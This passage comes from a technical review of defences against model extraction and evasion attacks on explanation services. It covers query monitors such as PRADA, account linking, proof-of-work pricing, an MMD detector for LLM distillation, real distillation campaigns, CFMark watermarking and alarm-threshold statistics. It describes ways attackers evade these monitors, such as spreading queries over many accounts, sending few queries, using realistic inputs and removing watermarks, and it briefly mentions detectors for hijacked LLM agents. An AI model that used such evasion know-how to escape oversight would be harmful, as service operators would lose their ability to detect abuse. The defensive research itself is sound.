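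Coverage can also stay low while an attack succeeds. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks by leveraging public data* (2019) describes a copying method that chooses the most informative queries it can. The paper speculates that a coverage monitor might detect the method, but that an informed attacker could accept less informative queries and cover only part of the space. Partial coverage may be enough for someone who only wants to evade the classifier. The applicant at (3, 2) only needs a surrogate that is accurate between that point and the nearest stretch of the boundary.

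### Attacks that need few requests

PRADA cannot raise an alarm until it has more than 100 distances. If the service returns two kinds of decision and the client has received both, the earliest possible alarm is at the 103rd request. Some attacks that use explanations finish before then. An exact nearest counterfactual can reveal a linear model in one request. With 100 requests, Aïvodji and colleagues reached a fidelity of 87 to 89 per cent on the COMPAS data and 97 per cent on the credit card data. A copy that predicted "no default" for every credit card user would probably have scored about 88.5 per cent. Oksuz and colleagues report that Autolycus produced a close copy of a logistic regression model for breast cancer with 100 requests. They also describe an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a digit classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 requests. Each answer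 contained the gradient, which shows how the model's output would respond to a small change in each feature.

Lowering the minimum would not solve the problem, because a small sample of distances gives little information about their distribution. Aïvodji and colleagues expect their attack to be very difficult to distinguish from regular use, because it sends few requests and does not adapt them to earlier answers. Dividing the requests among several accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, makes detection harder still. If ten accounts send 100 requests each, PRADA never runs its test. Juuti and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough accounts would defeat PRADA.

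Aïvodji and colleagues did not test their attack against a monitor, and Oksuz and colleagues call the evidence on query limits and monitors such as PRADA "partial or indirect". The objection is convincing when attackers have real records, but weaker when they invent their inputs, since invented inputs contain unusual combinations of values.

Whether a large number of requests suggests copying depends on who uses the service. A person who wants a loan might ask for three or four explanations, so an account that asks for 100 stands out without any statistical test. In a service for individual borrowers, the attacker therefore needs many accounts, and the operator can concentrate on finding out which accounts belong together. In a service for brokers, however, a legitimate account may make 100 requests in an ordinary morning.

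### Judging several accounts together

If an attacker divides the requests among several accounts, the operator can recombine them. Kesarwani and colleagues tested this with ten simulated attackers. After each had sent 1,000 queries, the highest extraction status was 28 per cent for a single attacker, 51 per cent for a group of three and 69 per cent for a group of five.

Checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since a thousand clients can form more than eight trillion groups of five. The researchers therefore used a greedy method, which starts with the client who has learned the most and repeatedly adds the one whose queries most increase the group's knowledge. Choosing five clients from a thousand this way takes about 5,000 comparisons. The method may miss the best group, but it is fast enough to run regularly.

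The method finds the clients who could together make the best copy of the model, whether or not they know each other. Five unrelated brokers, for example, cover more of the input space than one. A high status for a group is therefore evidence of extraction only if something else connects the accounts, such as a shared payment method, a shared address or closely coordinated timing. Kesarwani and colleagues did not test this because their simulations contained no honest clients.

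Pooling accounts doesn't help if the operator can't see any details that link them. A lender could instead verify each applicant's identity and allow one account per person. This makes extra accounts harder to get, but it doesn't stop a group of real people from sharing the answers they receive.

### Charging for information instead of requests

Counting requests gives them all equal weight, although some answers reveal much more about the model than others. Kesarwani and colleagues suggested that a service could price each query according to how much of the model has been extracted. Dziedzic and colleagues built and tested a related system for predictions, in which the client must use computing time to get an answer.

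Before receiving an answer, the client has to solve a puzzle. The server sends a string of characters, and the client must add an ending so that the hash of the whole string (a number calculated from it) begins with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so ten more zeros make the puzzle about a thousand times harder. The server can check the solution with one calculation.

The number of zeros depends on how much the client's queries have revealed so far. To estimate this, the operator uses a method from privacy research called PATE, which trains many models, called teachers, on the operator's data. The teachers vote on each query, and the estimate depends on how likely random noise in the vote count would be to change the winner. With two classes this probability is

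½ × erfc((votes for the winner − votes for the other class) / 2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument rises from 0. With 100 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 95 to 5 gives a probability of practically zero, while a vote of 55 to 45 gives 24 per cent. The disputed query costs the client more.

The server adds up these costs for each client and compares the total with the total expected from an honest user. It stores only one number per client. In tests with four datasets and eight attacks, attackers' costs grew up to seven times as fast as those of honest users. The puzzles increased attackers' computing effort by up to 100 times but less than doubled that of honest users.

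These results may not hold for counterfactuals. Dziedzic and colleagues simulated a legitimate user as someone who sends randomly chosen records from the same source as the training data. The best-informed attacker in the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues does the same, so it would have to do only as much computational work as a legitimate user. The system also has to identify its users, so an attacker could spread queries across many accounts to keep each account's total low, unless the operator combines the totals.

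The measure of information would also need to change. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) examines the same puzzles for encoders, models that return a list of numbers instead of a class. It concludes that the method needs a model of legitimate behaviour and a usable measure of leakage, and that PATE does not provide such a measure for encoders because there are no class predictions to vote on. A counterfactual service does return classes, but the teachers' vote would measure only what the decision reveals. The teachers would refuse an applicant far below the boundary almost unanimously, so the applicant would get a very easy puzzle but still receive a point on the boundary.

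No budget can protect a linear model if the service returns exact nearest counterfactuals, because one explanation may be enough to copy the model. For models that take hundreds of answers to copy, limiting the information each client receives could work better than limiting the number of requests, but no published experiment appears to have tried this with counterfactuals.

### Comparing a whole window of traffic with ordinary use

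Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe a detector for services that give access to large language models. It tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one client or many, differs as a whole from ordinary traffic, so it does not need to work out which accounts belong together.

A small language model first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The detector then compares the window with a sample of past honest queries by calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

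MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window contains ordinary queries, the three averages are about the same and the result is close to 0. If the averages are 0.8 within the window, 0.5 within the sample and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.4. The detector averages the result over 20 samples of honest queries.

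The detector needs no examples of attacks to set its alarm threshold. It compares 1,000 pairs of honest samples and uses the value that 95 per cent of the results fall below. Far fewer than 5 per cent of honest windows raised false alarms, probably because an average over 20 samples varies less than a single comparison.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts or text from Wikipedia. The researchers also adapted six other methods to the same task, including PRADA; SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries; and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries are from the centre of ordinary traffic.

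| Method | False-positive rate | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

*Share of honest windows flagged, and share of windows detected for different proportions of attack queries, in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.*

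PRADA did worse still when the researchers kept its original procedure. It flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, which is no better than random guessing. Its assumption about distances does not seem to hold for text.

The new detector needs large windows to find a small share of attack queries. In tests on five of the combinations, when 5 per cent of the queries were attacks, it detected 74.4 per cent of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2 per cent of windows of 100. It easily detected windows made up entirely of attack queries at every size tested. In one test, when attackers chose queries that looked more ordinary, detection of windows with 5 per cent attack queries fell from 84 to 70 per cent, but the resulting copy agreed with the original model on 70 per cent of inputs instead of 78.

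The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When attack queries made up 1 per cent of the supposedly honest records, detection at the 5 per cent level fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent. When they made up 5 per cent, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows. If somebody is already copying the model when monitoring starts, the detector could therefore treat the attack as normal.

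The same test could compare explanation requests, using the applicants' features directly instead of converted text. It should detect attackers who draw each feature separately. If an attacker copied the model with 100 requests, those requests would fill about 7 per cent of a window of 1,500, even if each came from a different account. But the test only detects differences from ordinary traffic, so it would miss an attacker who used real applicants' records and might flag an honest broker who serves only students.

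### Large-scale copying of language models

AI companies have used some of these ideas against real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, described how three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, or roughly 700 per account. A single prompt could look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, and some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their requests. Anthropic uses classifiers to recognise such traffic and other tools to link the accounts, and it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. According to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), newer methods have reduced the data that copiers obtain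 by about 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract the reasoning that its models normally keep hidden. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that it did so without hard evidence. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn that copiers spread their requests over several providers so that no single one sees the whole pattern.

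These campaigns are easier to recognise than a series of counterfactual requests because they involve millions of exchanges and repetitive prompts. Someone copying a credit model might send a thousand records of different applicants, with no wording to compare. In its February account, Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate, the share of honest customers that the tools flag. An explanation service could most easily adopt the method of linking accounts, because payment methods and timing can connect them even when each request looks ordinary.

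## Watermarking explanations to recognise a copied model

An attacker who spreads requests over enough accounts, or collects explanations that other people received, can copy the classifier without raising an alarm, but the owner can still look for evidence in the copy afterwards. In *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, Guo, Choudhury and colleagues describe a method called CFMark, in which the service changes each counterfactual slightly before returning it. A surrogate trained on the changed counterfactuals becomes more confident about them than about the originals, and the owner can test for this difference. Unlike noise added to make a surrogate less accurate, CFMark leaves the attacker with a working copy, which the owner may be able to recognise.

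### Why the mark has to be in the answers

Many older watermarks are built into the model itself. The owner trains the model to give secret wrong answers to a few unusual inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. This can expose someone who stole the model file, but it often fails against model extraction because the attacker never asks about the secret inputs and so never learns their answers.

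*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) measured this failure on four datasets, using neural networks and hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each input as a very long list of numbers. The surrogates agreed closely with the original models on ordinary inputs, but on the 50 secret inputs they gave the owner's answers no more often than chance. The watermark test therefore identified none of them as copies.

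CFMark avoids this problem by marking the data the attacker trains on. The mark reaches the surrogate no matter how many accounts the attacker used, and even if the attacker got the counterfactuals from someone else. However, the test shows only that someone trained a model on the counterfactuals, not which client passed them on.

Later work has combined watermarks with explanations in other ways. *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model so that its feature attributions for certain inputs encode the owner's mark, while its predictions stay correct. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2025) also uses explanations to mark models that classify networks of connected items. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) marks a service's predictions. None of these methods marks the counterfactuals that clients receive,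 and CFMark appears to have no direct successor. A review by Oksuz and colleagues of work up to August 2026 compares 12 defences against attacks that use explanations, and none of the defences is a watermark.

### Choosing the mark

CFMark takes a counterfactual c and returns c + θ, where θ is a list of small changes, one for each feature, chosen separately for each counterfactual. In the experiments, Guo and colleagues rescaled every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed θ to change it by at most 0.05. They did not change categorical features such as occupation, so with this setup CFMark would be unable to mark counterfactuals for a classifier that uses only categorical features.

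Changing a feature by a twentieth of its range can matter a good deal to an applicant. If a and b in the lender's example both run from 0 to 10, the mark can move each by up to 0.5. The counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) might become (4.46, 3.78), and the applicant at (3, 2) would have to move 2.3 units instead of 1.6. It might instead become (3.46, 2.78), which the lender would refuse, or (3.56, 3.68), where the two changes nearly cancel out and the score is 0.08.

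To find a good mark, the owner simulates the attack with two models. The simulated surrogate learns from the attacker's inputs and the marked counterfactuals, while the simulated innocent model learns from the same inputs without the counterfactuals. Both also learn from a sample of the owner's training data, so that the mark doesn't depend too closely on one set of requests.

Let f, s and g be the probabilities of approval given by the real classifier, the simulated surrogate and the simulated innocent model. CFMark looks for the changes θ that maximise the average, over all the counterfactuals, of

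λ₁ log(s(c + θ) / s(c)) − λ₂ KL(f(c + θ) ‖ f(c)) − λ₃ log(g(c + θ) / g(c))

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are weights that the owner chooses.

- **Detectability.** The λ₁ term is large when the surrogate is more confident about the marked counterfactual than about the original. If its probability of approval rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the logarithm is 0.095.
- **Validity.** KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if the real classifier gives both versions the same probability. A fall from 0.55 to 0.54 costs only 0.0002, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, which turns an approval into a refusal, costs 0.02.
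- **Protection of innocent models.** The λ₃ term subtracts any extra confidence that the innocent model also shows. If its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the deduction is 0.017.

If all three weights were 1 and the real classifier's probability fell from 0.55 to 0.54, this mark would score about 0.08. The validity term makes refusals less likely but doesn't rule them out. The penalty for a fall from 0.505 to 0.495 is also only 0.0002, even though that fall reverses the decision.

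The owner can't solve for θ directly, because every change to the marks also changes the data the surrogate trains on. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the task as a two-level optimisation. At the inner level, both simulated models train for 5 or 10 steps. At the outer level, the program calculates how a small change in each mark would affect the objective, including through its effect on that training. It then moves each feature's mark by 0.0025 in the direction that improves the objective and caps each mark at 0.05. The marks start at zero, and the program repeats both levels 50 times.

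The researchers computed marks for batches of 16 to 128 counterfactuals. A live service has to answer each applicant separately, so it would need to fill the batch with earlier or simulated requests. It should also store each marked answer and return it whenever the same input arrives again. Otherwise an attacker could send one input from several accounts and learn about the mark by comparing the answers.

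### Testing a suspect model

When the owner finds a suspect model, they send it the original and marked versions of n counterfactuals and record the probability it returns for each. For each pair, d is the probability for the marked version minus the probability for the original. Any model will approve some applicants more confidently than others, and comparing two versions of the same counterfactual removes most of this variation.

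The owner then applies a paired t-test. The null hypothesis is that the average difference equals a margin τ, and the alternative is that it is larger. The margin allows for a small difference that an innocent model might also show. The test statistic is

t = √n × (average of d − τ) / standard deviation of d

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022) uses a statistic of the same form to recognise models trained on a marked dataset.

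Suppose the owner tests 100 pairs, the average difference is 0.06, the margin is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Then t = 10 × 0.04 / 0.15 = 2.67. For 100 pairs, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level is 1.66, so the owner concludes that somebody trained the model on marked counterfactuals.

The result depends heavily on the margin. Guo and colleagues set it at 0.05 in all but one of their settings, where it was 0.1. At 0.05, the same measurements give t = 0.67, and the suspect model is not flagged as a copy. The owner would need about 610 pairs to reach the cut-off.

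The published condition for rejecting the null hypothesis contains a sign error. The variance of the differences should be (Σd² − n × average²) / (n − 1), but the printed formula has a plus in the numerator instead of a minus. In the example, this would increase the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.17 and reduce t to 2.32. An owner who used the printed formula would miss some copies but would not accuse more innocent models.

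### How well CFMark recognised copies

Guo and colleagues tested CFMark on four datasets covering tumours, credit card defaults, home equity loans and business loans. They generated the counterfactuals with three programs: DiCE, Growing Spheres, which searches at random, and C-CHVAE, which uses a generative model to look for plausible inputs. For each of the 12 combinations of dataset and program, they drew 50 sets of records and carried out three attacks on each set. One attack used only predictions, while the other two, the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues and DualCF by Wang and colleagues, also used counterfactuals. This produced 1,800 surrogates, each built with at most 128 queries.

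The test should flag the surrogates from the two attacks that use counterfactuals and pass those trained only on predictions. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × correct accusations / (2 × correct accusations + false accusations + missed copies)

| Program that generated the counterfactuals | Tumours | Credit card defaults | Home equity loans | Business loans |
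|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

*F1 scores in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.*

The average is about 0.89, up from 0.85 in the first version of *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, published in May 2024. Each combination contained 100 surrogates that the test should flag and 50 that it should pass. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a test that flagged every surrogate would score 200 / 250 = 0.80. The average for C-CHVAE was also 0.80.

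An F1 score also combines missed copies and false alarms into one number. With 100 copies and 50 other models, a score of 0.90 could mean that the test found 82 copies and flagged none of the other models, or that it found all 100 copies but also flagged 22 of the others. Guo and colleagues describe the test as generally good at both detecting copies and clearing other models. Its worst score was 0.52, for C-CHVAE on the credit card data, which means it missed between 47 and 65 of the 100 copies.

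On average, the mark had little effect on the quality of the explanations. The share of counterfactuals that the classifier approved fell by 1.3 per cent, and the distance from the original input grew by 1.6 per cent. The largest loss was on the home equity data, where C-CHVAE's counterfactuals all worked before marking and 94 per cent worked afterwards, so six in every 100 applicants who followed the marked advice exactly would be refused. A service can check each marked counterfactual and return the original if the mark has broken it, but this weakens the trace.

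The method is sensitive to its settings. Guo and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and margin separately for each combination. When they replaced the KL divergence in the validity term with a difference of logarithms, the F1 score for DiCE on the credit card data fell from 0.97 to 0, and the score for C-CHVAE on the tumour data fell from 0.92 to 0.13. An owner would therefore have to simulate attacks on its own classifier before relying on the watermarks.

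### Attempts to remove the mark

Someone who suspects a watermark can try to remove it from the surrogate. Guo and colleagues tried two common methods. Fine-tuning (training the surrogate further) hardly affected detection. Pruning (deleting parts of the network) had more effect, but the test still detected over three-quarters of the copies after about 60 per cent pruning. At that level, the surrogates also agreed less often with the original classifier, which made them worse copies.

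These tests used DiCE on the credit card data, the combination with the second-highest F1 score, and began after the surrogate had learned the mark. An attacker could instead alter the counterfactuals before training, for example by rounding them or adding noise larger than the mark. Some of the altered points would fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but the attacker could correct their labels with ordinary prediction requests. Guo and colleagues tested neither this attack nor the exact methods for recovering linear models and decision trees, which calculate the rule from the answers instead of training a surrogate on them.

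### The risk to innocent models

The term that limits false positives was essential. When Guo and colleagues set its weight λ₃ to 0, using DiCE on the credit card data, the test flagged 48 of the 50 models that had not been trained on counterfactuals. It flagged 2 at a weight of 0.5 and none at a weight of 1. At every setting, it flagged all the surrogates that had been trained on counterfactuals.

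The lender's example suggests a reason. Moving a counterfactual from (3.96, 3.28) to (4.46, 3.78) takes it further into the approval region. Any sensible credit model will be more confident there, so this mark would make every competitor's model look like a copy. The λ₃ term removes the advantage of such marks.

This experiment also shows that a test at the 5 per cent level can have a false-positive rate of 96 per cent. The 5 per cent covers only random variation in the choice of pairs, and it assumes that an innocent model's true average difference is no larger than the margin. If a competitor's innocent model has a true difference of 0.06 and the margin is 0.05, testing more pairs makes a false accusation more likely.

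How often that happens in practice is unknown. The 50 models that the test should have passed were also copies of the classifier, trained on its predictions but not on its counterfactuals. Guo and colleagues did not test models that other developers had built independently from their own data. A false accusation would harm those developers most.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) explains why the false positive rate is hard to find. The accuser would have to know how the suspect model would behave if its developer had not used the data, but can't retrain the model to find out. Testing the model on other data doesn't solve the problem, because that data may differ from the disputed data in ways unrelated to training.

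Their solution is to choose the mark at random. Suppose the owner prepares 1,000 possible marks and secretly draws one to use. Later, the owner ranks all 1,000 by how strongly the suspect model responds to them. If the model is independent of the draw, the chance that the real mark ranks among the top 10 is at most 1 per cent. This limit holds however the model otherwise behaves. CFMark calculates its marks instead of drawing them at random, so it lacks this guarantee. An owner could perhaps calculate many good marks and draw one of them, but nobody appears to have tested whether the trace would still be strong enough to detect.

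The guarantee also requires that releasing the marked data doesn't influence what innocent developers collect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that never trained on the Harry Potter books but learned Harry's name from the rest of the internet. Counterfactuals pose a similar problem because people are supposed to follow them. If many applicants reach the incomes and savings that the marked advice recommends, their new records may end up in other lenders' training data. A competitor's model could then show a trace of the mark even though nobody copied anything.

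### Dishonest owners and repeated tests

An owner may also accuse a competitor in bad faith. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser can replace the proper test inputs with adversarial examples, which often affect many models in the same way. Their false claims succeeded against every ownership test they tried, and some were against the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition. They did not examine CFMark, which is newer, but a model owner using it could cheat by setting λ₃ to 0.

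Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that accusers must commit to their evidence in advance. The owner publishes a timestamped code that fixes the test data without revealing them, and a judge later checks that the data match the code. For CFMark, the commitment should cover the pairs, the margin and the number of pairs, so that the owner can't adjust them after seeing the results. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) recommends timestamps because a thief may add a second watermark to a stolen model and claim to be its owner.

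Timestamps don't prevent false claims that the accuser prepared in advance. A judge can guard against such claims by training several independent models and giving them the same test. If the test also identifies them as copies, its result is worthless as evidence against the suspect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe ways of setting the threshold for identifying a copy from independent models, from known copies or from the average of both. Using only independent models makes false claims easier, while using only known copies makes it easier for a thief to escape detection.

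Even an honest owner with a well-calibrated test will eventually make a false accusation if it tests enough innocent models. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and 20 innocent models, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64 per cent if the errors are independent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the owner can test each model at the 0.25 per cent level. For 100 pairs, this raises the cut-off from 1.66 to about 2.87, so the suspect with t = 2.67 would no longer be flagged. The owner therefore has to count every model it tests, including those it never accuses anyone of copying.

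### Copies that the owner can't test

CFMark needs the suspect model's probabilities, but many services return only a decision. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes an alternative for marked image datasets, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the predicted labels. The test works when the mark changes the label, but a counterfactual's mark usually doesn't, so most pairs would show no difference. For example, a surrogate that gives the original a probability of 0.60 and the marked version 0.66 approves both.

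The operator of the suspect model may also recognise the test, because the owner sends many pairs of almost identical inputs, the pattern that stateful monitors look for. *Class-feature Watermark* points out that a thief can filter out suspected test inputs and withhold the correct answers. The owner can make the test harder to recognise by spreading the queries over time and mixing them with ordinary ones.

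The greatest limitation for detecting evasion is that the owner cannot test a private surrogate on which an attacker practises. CFMark is more useful against a competitor who offers the copied model as a service, or a criminal who sells access to it. The owner can then query the copy, if they know about it and the service returns probabilities.

Some attackers never create a marked model. The applicant at (3, 2) who receives a counterfactual and falsely reports its values trains no model, so the t-test cannot be applied. An attacker who uses only predictions, as in the Cutpurse attack, can build a surrogate without receiving a mark. Marking the predictions as well, as *Neural Honeytrace* does, might expose that surrogate if it became public, but would not reveal it if the attacker kept it private.

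## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

Most monitors raise an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold flags fewer honest clients but misses more attackers. Hooda and colleagues derived limits on this trade-off. The best threshold also depends on how rare attackers are, which the monitor can't measure.

### Why most alarms can be false

If one client in 1,000 is an attacker, a monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent raises 90 real alarms and 999 false ones among 100,000 clients. Its precision is only about 8 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent without missing more attackers would reduce the false alarms to about 100 and raise precision to about 47 per cent. Catching all 100 attackers at the original false-positive rate would raise precision only to about 9 per cent.

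In general, if π is the share of clients who are attackers,

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

If there are 100 attackers and the monitor detects 90 per cent of them, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.09 per cent for at least half the alarms to be real, and about 0.01 per cent for nine out of ten to be real.

An operator rarely knows π. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) uses the same figures for a system that detects impersonation in calls, and recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates.

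| Share of clients who are attackers | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% |

*Precision of a monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent.*

Ho and colleagues also suggest checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. If 50 of the 100 attackers are among the 5,000 clients who apply for the largest loans, monitoring only those clients raises the precision from 8 to 48 per cent, but the operator cannot catch the other 50 attackers.

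A monitor's false-positive rate per request can also be much lower than its rate per client. If each honest request has a 0.1 per cent chance of raising an alarm and the errors are independent, a client who sends ten honest requests has about a 1 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm.

### Choosing a threshold from honest traffic

A simple way to set the threshold is to run the monitor on past honest clients and choose the value that only one in 1,000 of them crosses. If none of n honest clients raises an alarm, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 honest clients without an alarm. The two-phase monitor of Lee and colleagues flagged none of 100 honest sequences of each kind, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per cent.

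The choice of honest clients matters as much as their number. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents acting on an attacker's hidden instructions. One detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 per cent of deliberately difficult ones. If 2 per cent of all sessions were attacks, its precision (the share of flagged sessions that are attacks) would be 11.7 per cent when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when all were difficult.

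Some honest clients are difficult cases for the monitor because they follow the explanation service's advice in stages and keep asking for new explanations. Suppose they make up one in twenty of 100,000 honest clients, and the monitor flags 5 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of the other honest clients. It then raises 345 false alarms, 250 of them about people who are using recourse as intended. If it also detects 90 attackers, its precision is 21 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if it flagged only 0.1 per cent of all honest clients.

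A threshold can also stop working when the traffic changes. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the same detector on a field of work missing from its training data, its false-positive rate rose from 12–32 per cent to 50–72 per cent, depending on the field. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field lowered the average to 22–31 per cent. A car lender that starts offering mortgages should therefore recheck its threshold.

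### Combining signals and limiting the workload

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals, such as a series of similar requests and a reported income that the employer doesn't confirm. Suppose each signal has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Rule | Attackers detected | Honest clients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 999 | 8% |
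| Either of two independent signals | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both signals, if independent | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both signals, if a tenth of honest clients with the first also have the second | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Requiring both signals helps most when they wrongly flag different people. Two monitors that measure the similarity of requests will often flag the same honest person, while a check of the applicant's income uses different evidence. The operator can also use an expensive second check, because only the 1,089 clients with the first signal need it.

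An analyst may have to review each alarm, so *HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting intrusions on computers, treats a very low false-positive rate as critical. If a review takes 20 minutes, 1,089 alarms take 363 hours, or about four hours for each attacker found. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 63 hours, or about 42 minutes per attacker. Four hours may be worth it to stop a large fraudulent loan, but probably not to stop someone copying a cheap model. The operator also has to consider the harm to honest clients, which depends on what happens after an alarm.

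### A game between a service and an unknown user

A service can reconsider its decision after every request, and an attacker who expects this can choose when to stop asking. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2024) models this as a signalling game, in which one player has to infer the other's type from their behaviour. The attacker's goal is membership inference, which means learning whether a record was in a model's training data. For a hospital's model, this could reveal that someone had been a patient there.

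The attack uses the variance of the feature attributions, defined here as the sum of their squared differences from their mean. One of the attribution methods, Gradient\*Input, multiplies each feature by how strongly the score responds to it. For the lender's applicant at (3, 2), this gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the variance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Training records tend to have a lower variance than other records, so the attacker sends repeated requests to find the threshold that best separates the two groups.

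The game has two players:

- **The user** is either honest or malicious, and only the user knows which. The user sees the variance of each explanation received.
- **The system** consists of the model and its explainer. It has the history of variances and a record of the user's activity, but not the user's type. It holds a belief π, here the probability that this user is honest, and adds more noise to explanations when π is low.

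At every moment, a malicious user can ask for another explanation or stop and attack, and the system can answer or block the user. The attacker gains from further explanations but loses by being blocked. The system gains from serving honest users, gains more from blocking an attacker, and loses if an attack succeeds. The variance follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random path with a steady trend and fluctuations proportional to its current size.

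The result is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends only on the current variance and the belief π, and neither can gain by choosing differently. The system blocks the user once the variance reaches a cut-off, U(π). A malicious user keeps asking while the variance is below another cut-off, L(π), and above it sometimes asks and sometimes stops. Kumari and colleagues derive conditions under which exactly one such equilibrium exists.

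They also calculate an upper limit on the variance that the system should tolerate:

limit = β / (β − 1) × c(r − μ) / (k − e)

Here c is the cost of detecting an attacker, k and e are what the system earns per unit of variance from blocking an attacker and from serving an honest user, r is the rate at which players discount later gains, and μ is the trend in the variance. The number β is greater than 1 and depends on r, μ and the size of the fluctuations. The variance the system should tolerate doubles if the cost of detection doubles, and halves if the advantage of blocking doubles.

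The published rule for updating the belief that a user is honest appears to contain a mistake. Let π be the initial probability that the user is honest, and R the probability that a malicious user would have behaved as this one has so far. If an honest user would certainly have behaved this way, Bayes' rule gives π / (π + (1 − π)R). The paper has 1 / (1 + (1 − π)R), with 1 in place of π in two places. For π = 0.5 and R = 0.5, the paper's rule gives 0.8 instead of 0.67. The difference is tiny when nearly all users are honest.

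### What the simulations of the game showed

Kumari and colleagues simulated 100 stages of the game for each of five datasets: shopping records, hospital records, census records and two collections of photographs. They estimated the trend and fluctuations of the variance from real explanations, then generated the later values at random, so no simulated attacker chose any inputs.

The equilibrium appeared for every dataset except CIFAR-10, one of the photograph collections, where the variance fluctuated too much. With Gradient\*Input, the resulting threshold correctly identified more than half of the training records in the other four datasets. With three other attribution methods, it identified every training record in the shopping and hospital data.

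These figures are weak evidence of how well the attack works, because every record in the test came from the training data. An attacker who answered "yes" every time would also have scored 100 per cent. The simulations included no honest users either, so they don't measure how many the system would have blocked by mistake.

### Adapting the game to counterfactuals and evasion

A version for counterfactuals would need a different measure of the attacker's progress. For membership inference, it could be the distance from a record to its counterfactual. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses this distance. In one setting, the attack identified 5.13 per cent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but in several others it did little better than chance. For model extraction, the measure could be the fidelity of the surrogate, which rises fairly gradually.

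Evasion is harder to model as a geometric Brownian motion, which has no jumps, because one counterfactual can take the applicant at (3, 2) straight to the boundary. The system would have to decide before giving its first answer, when it has little evidence beyond the share of attackers among its clients.

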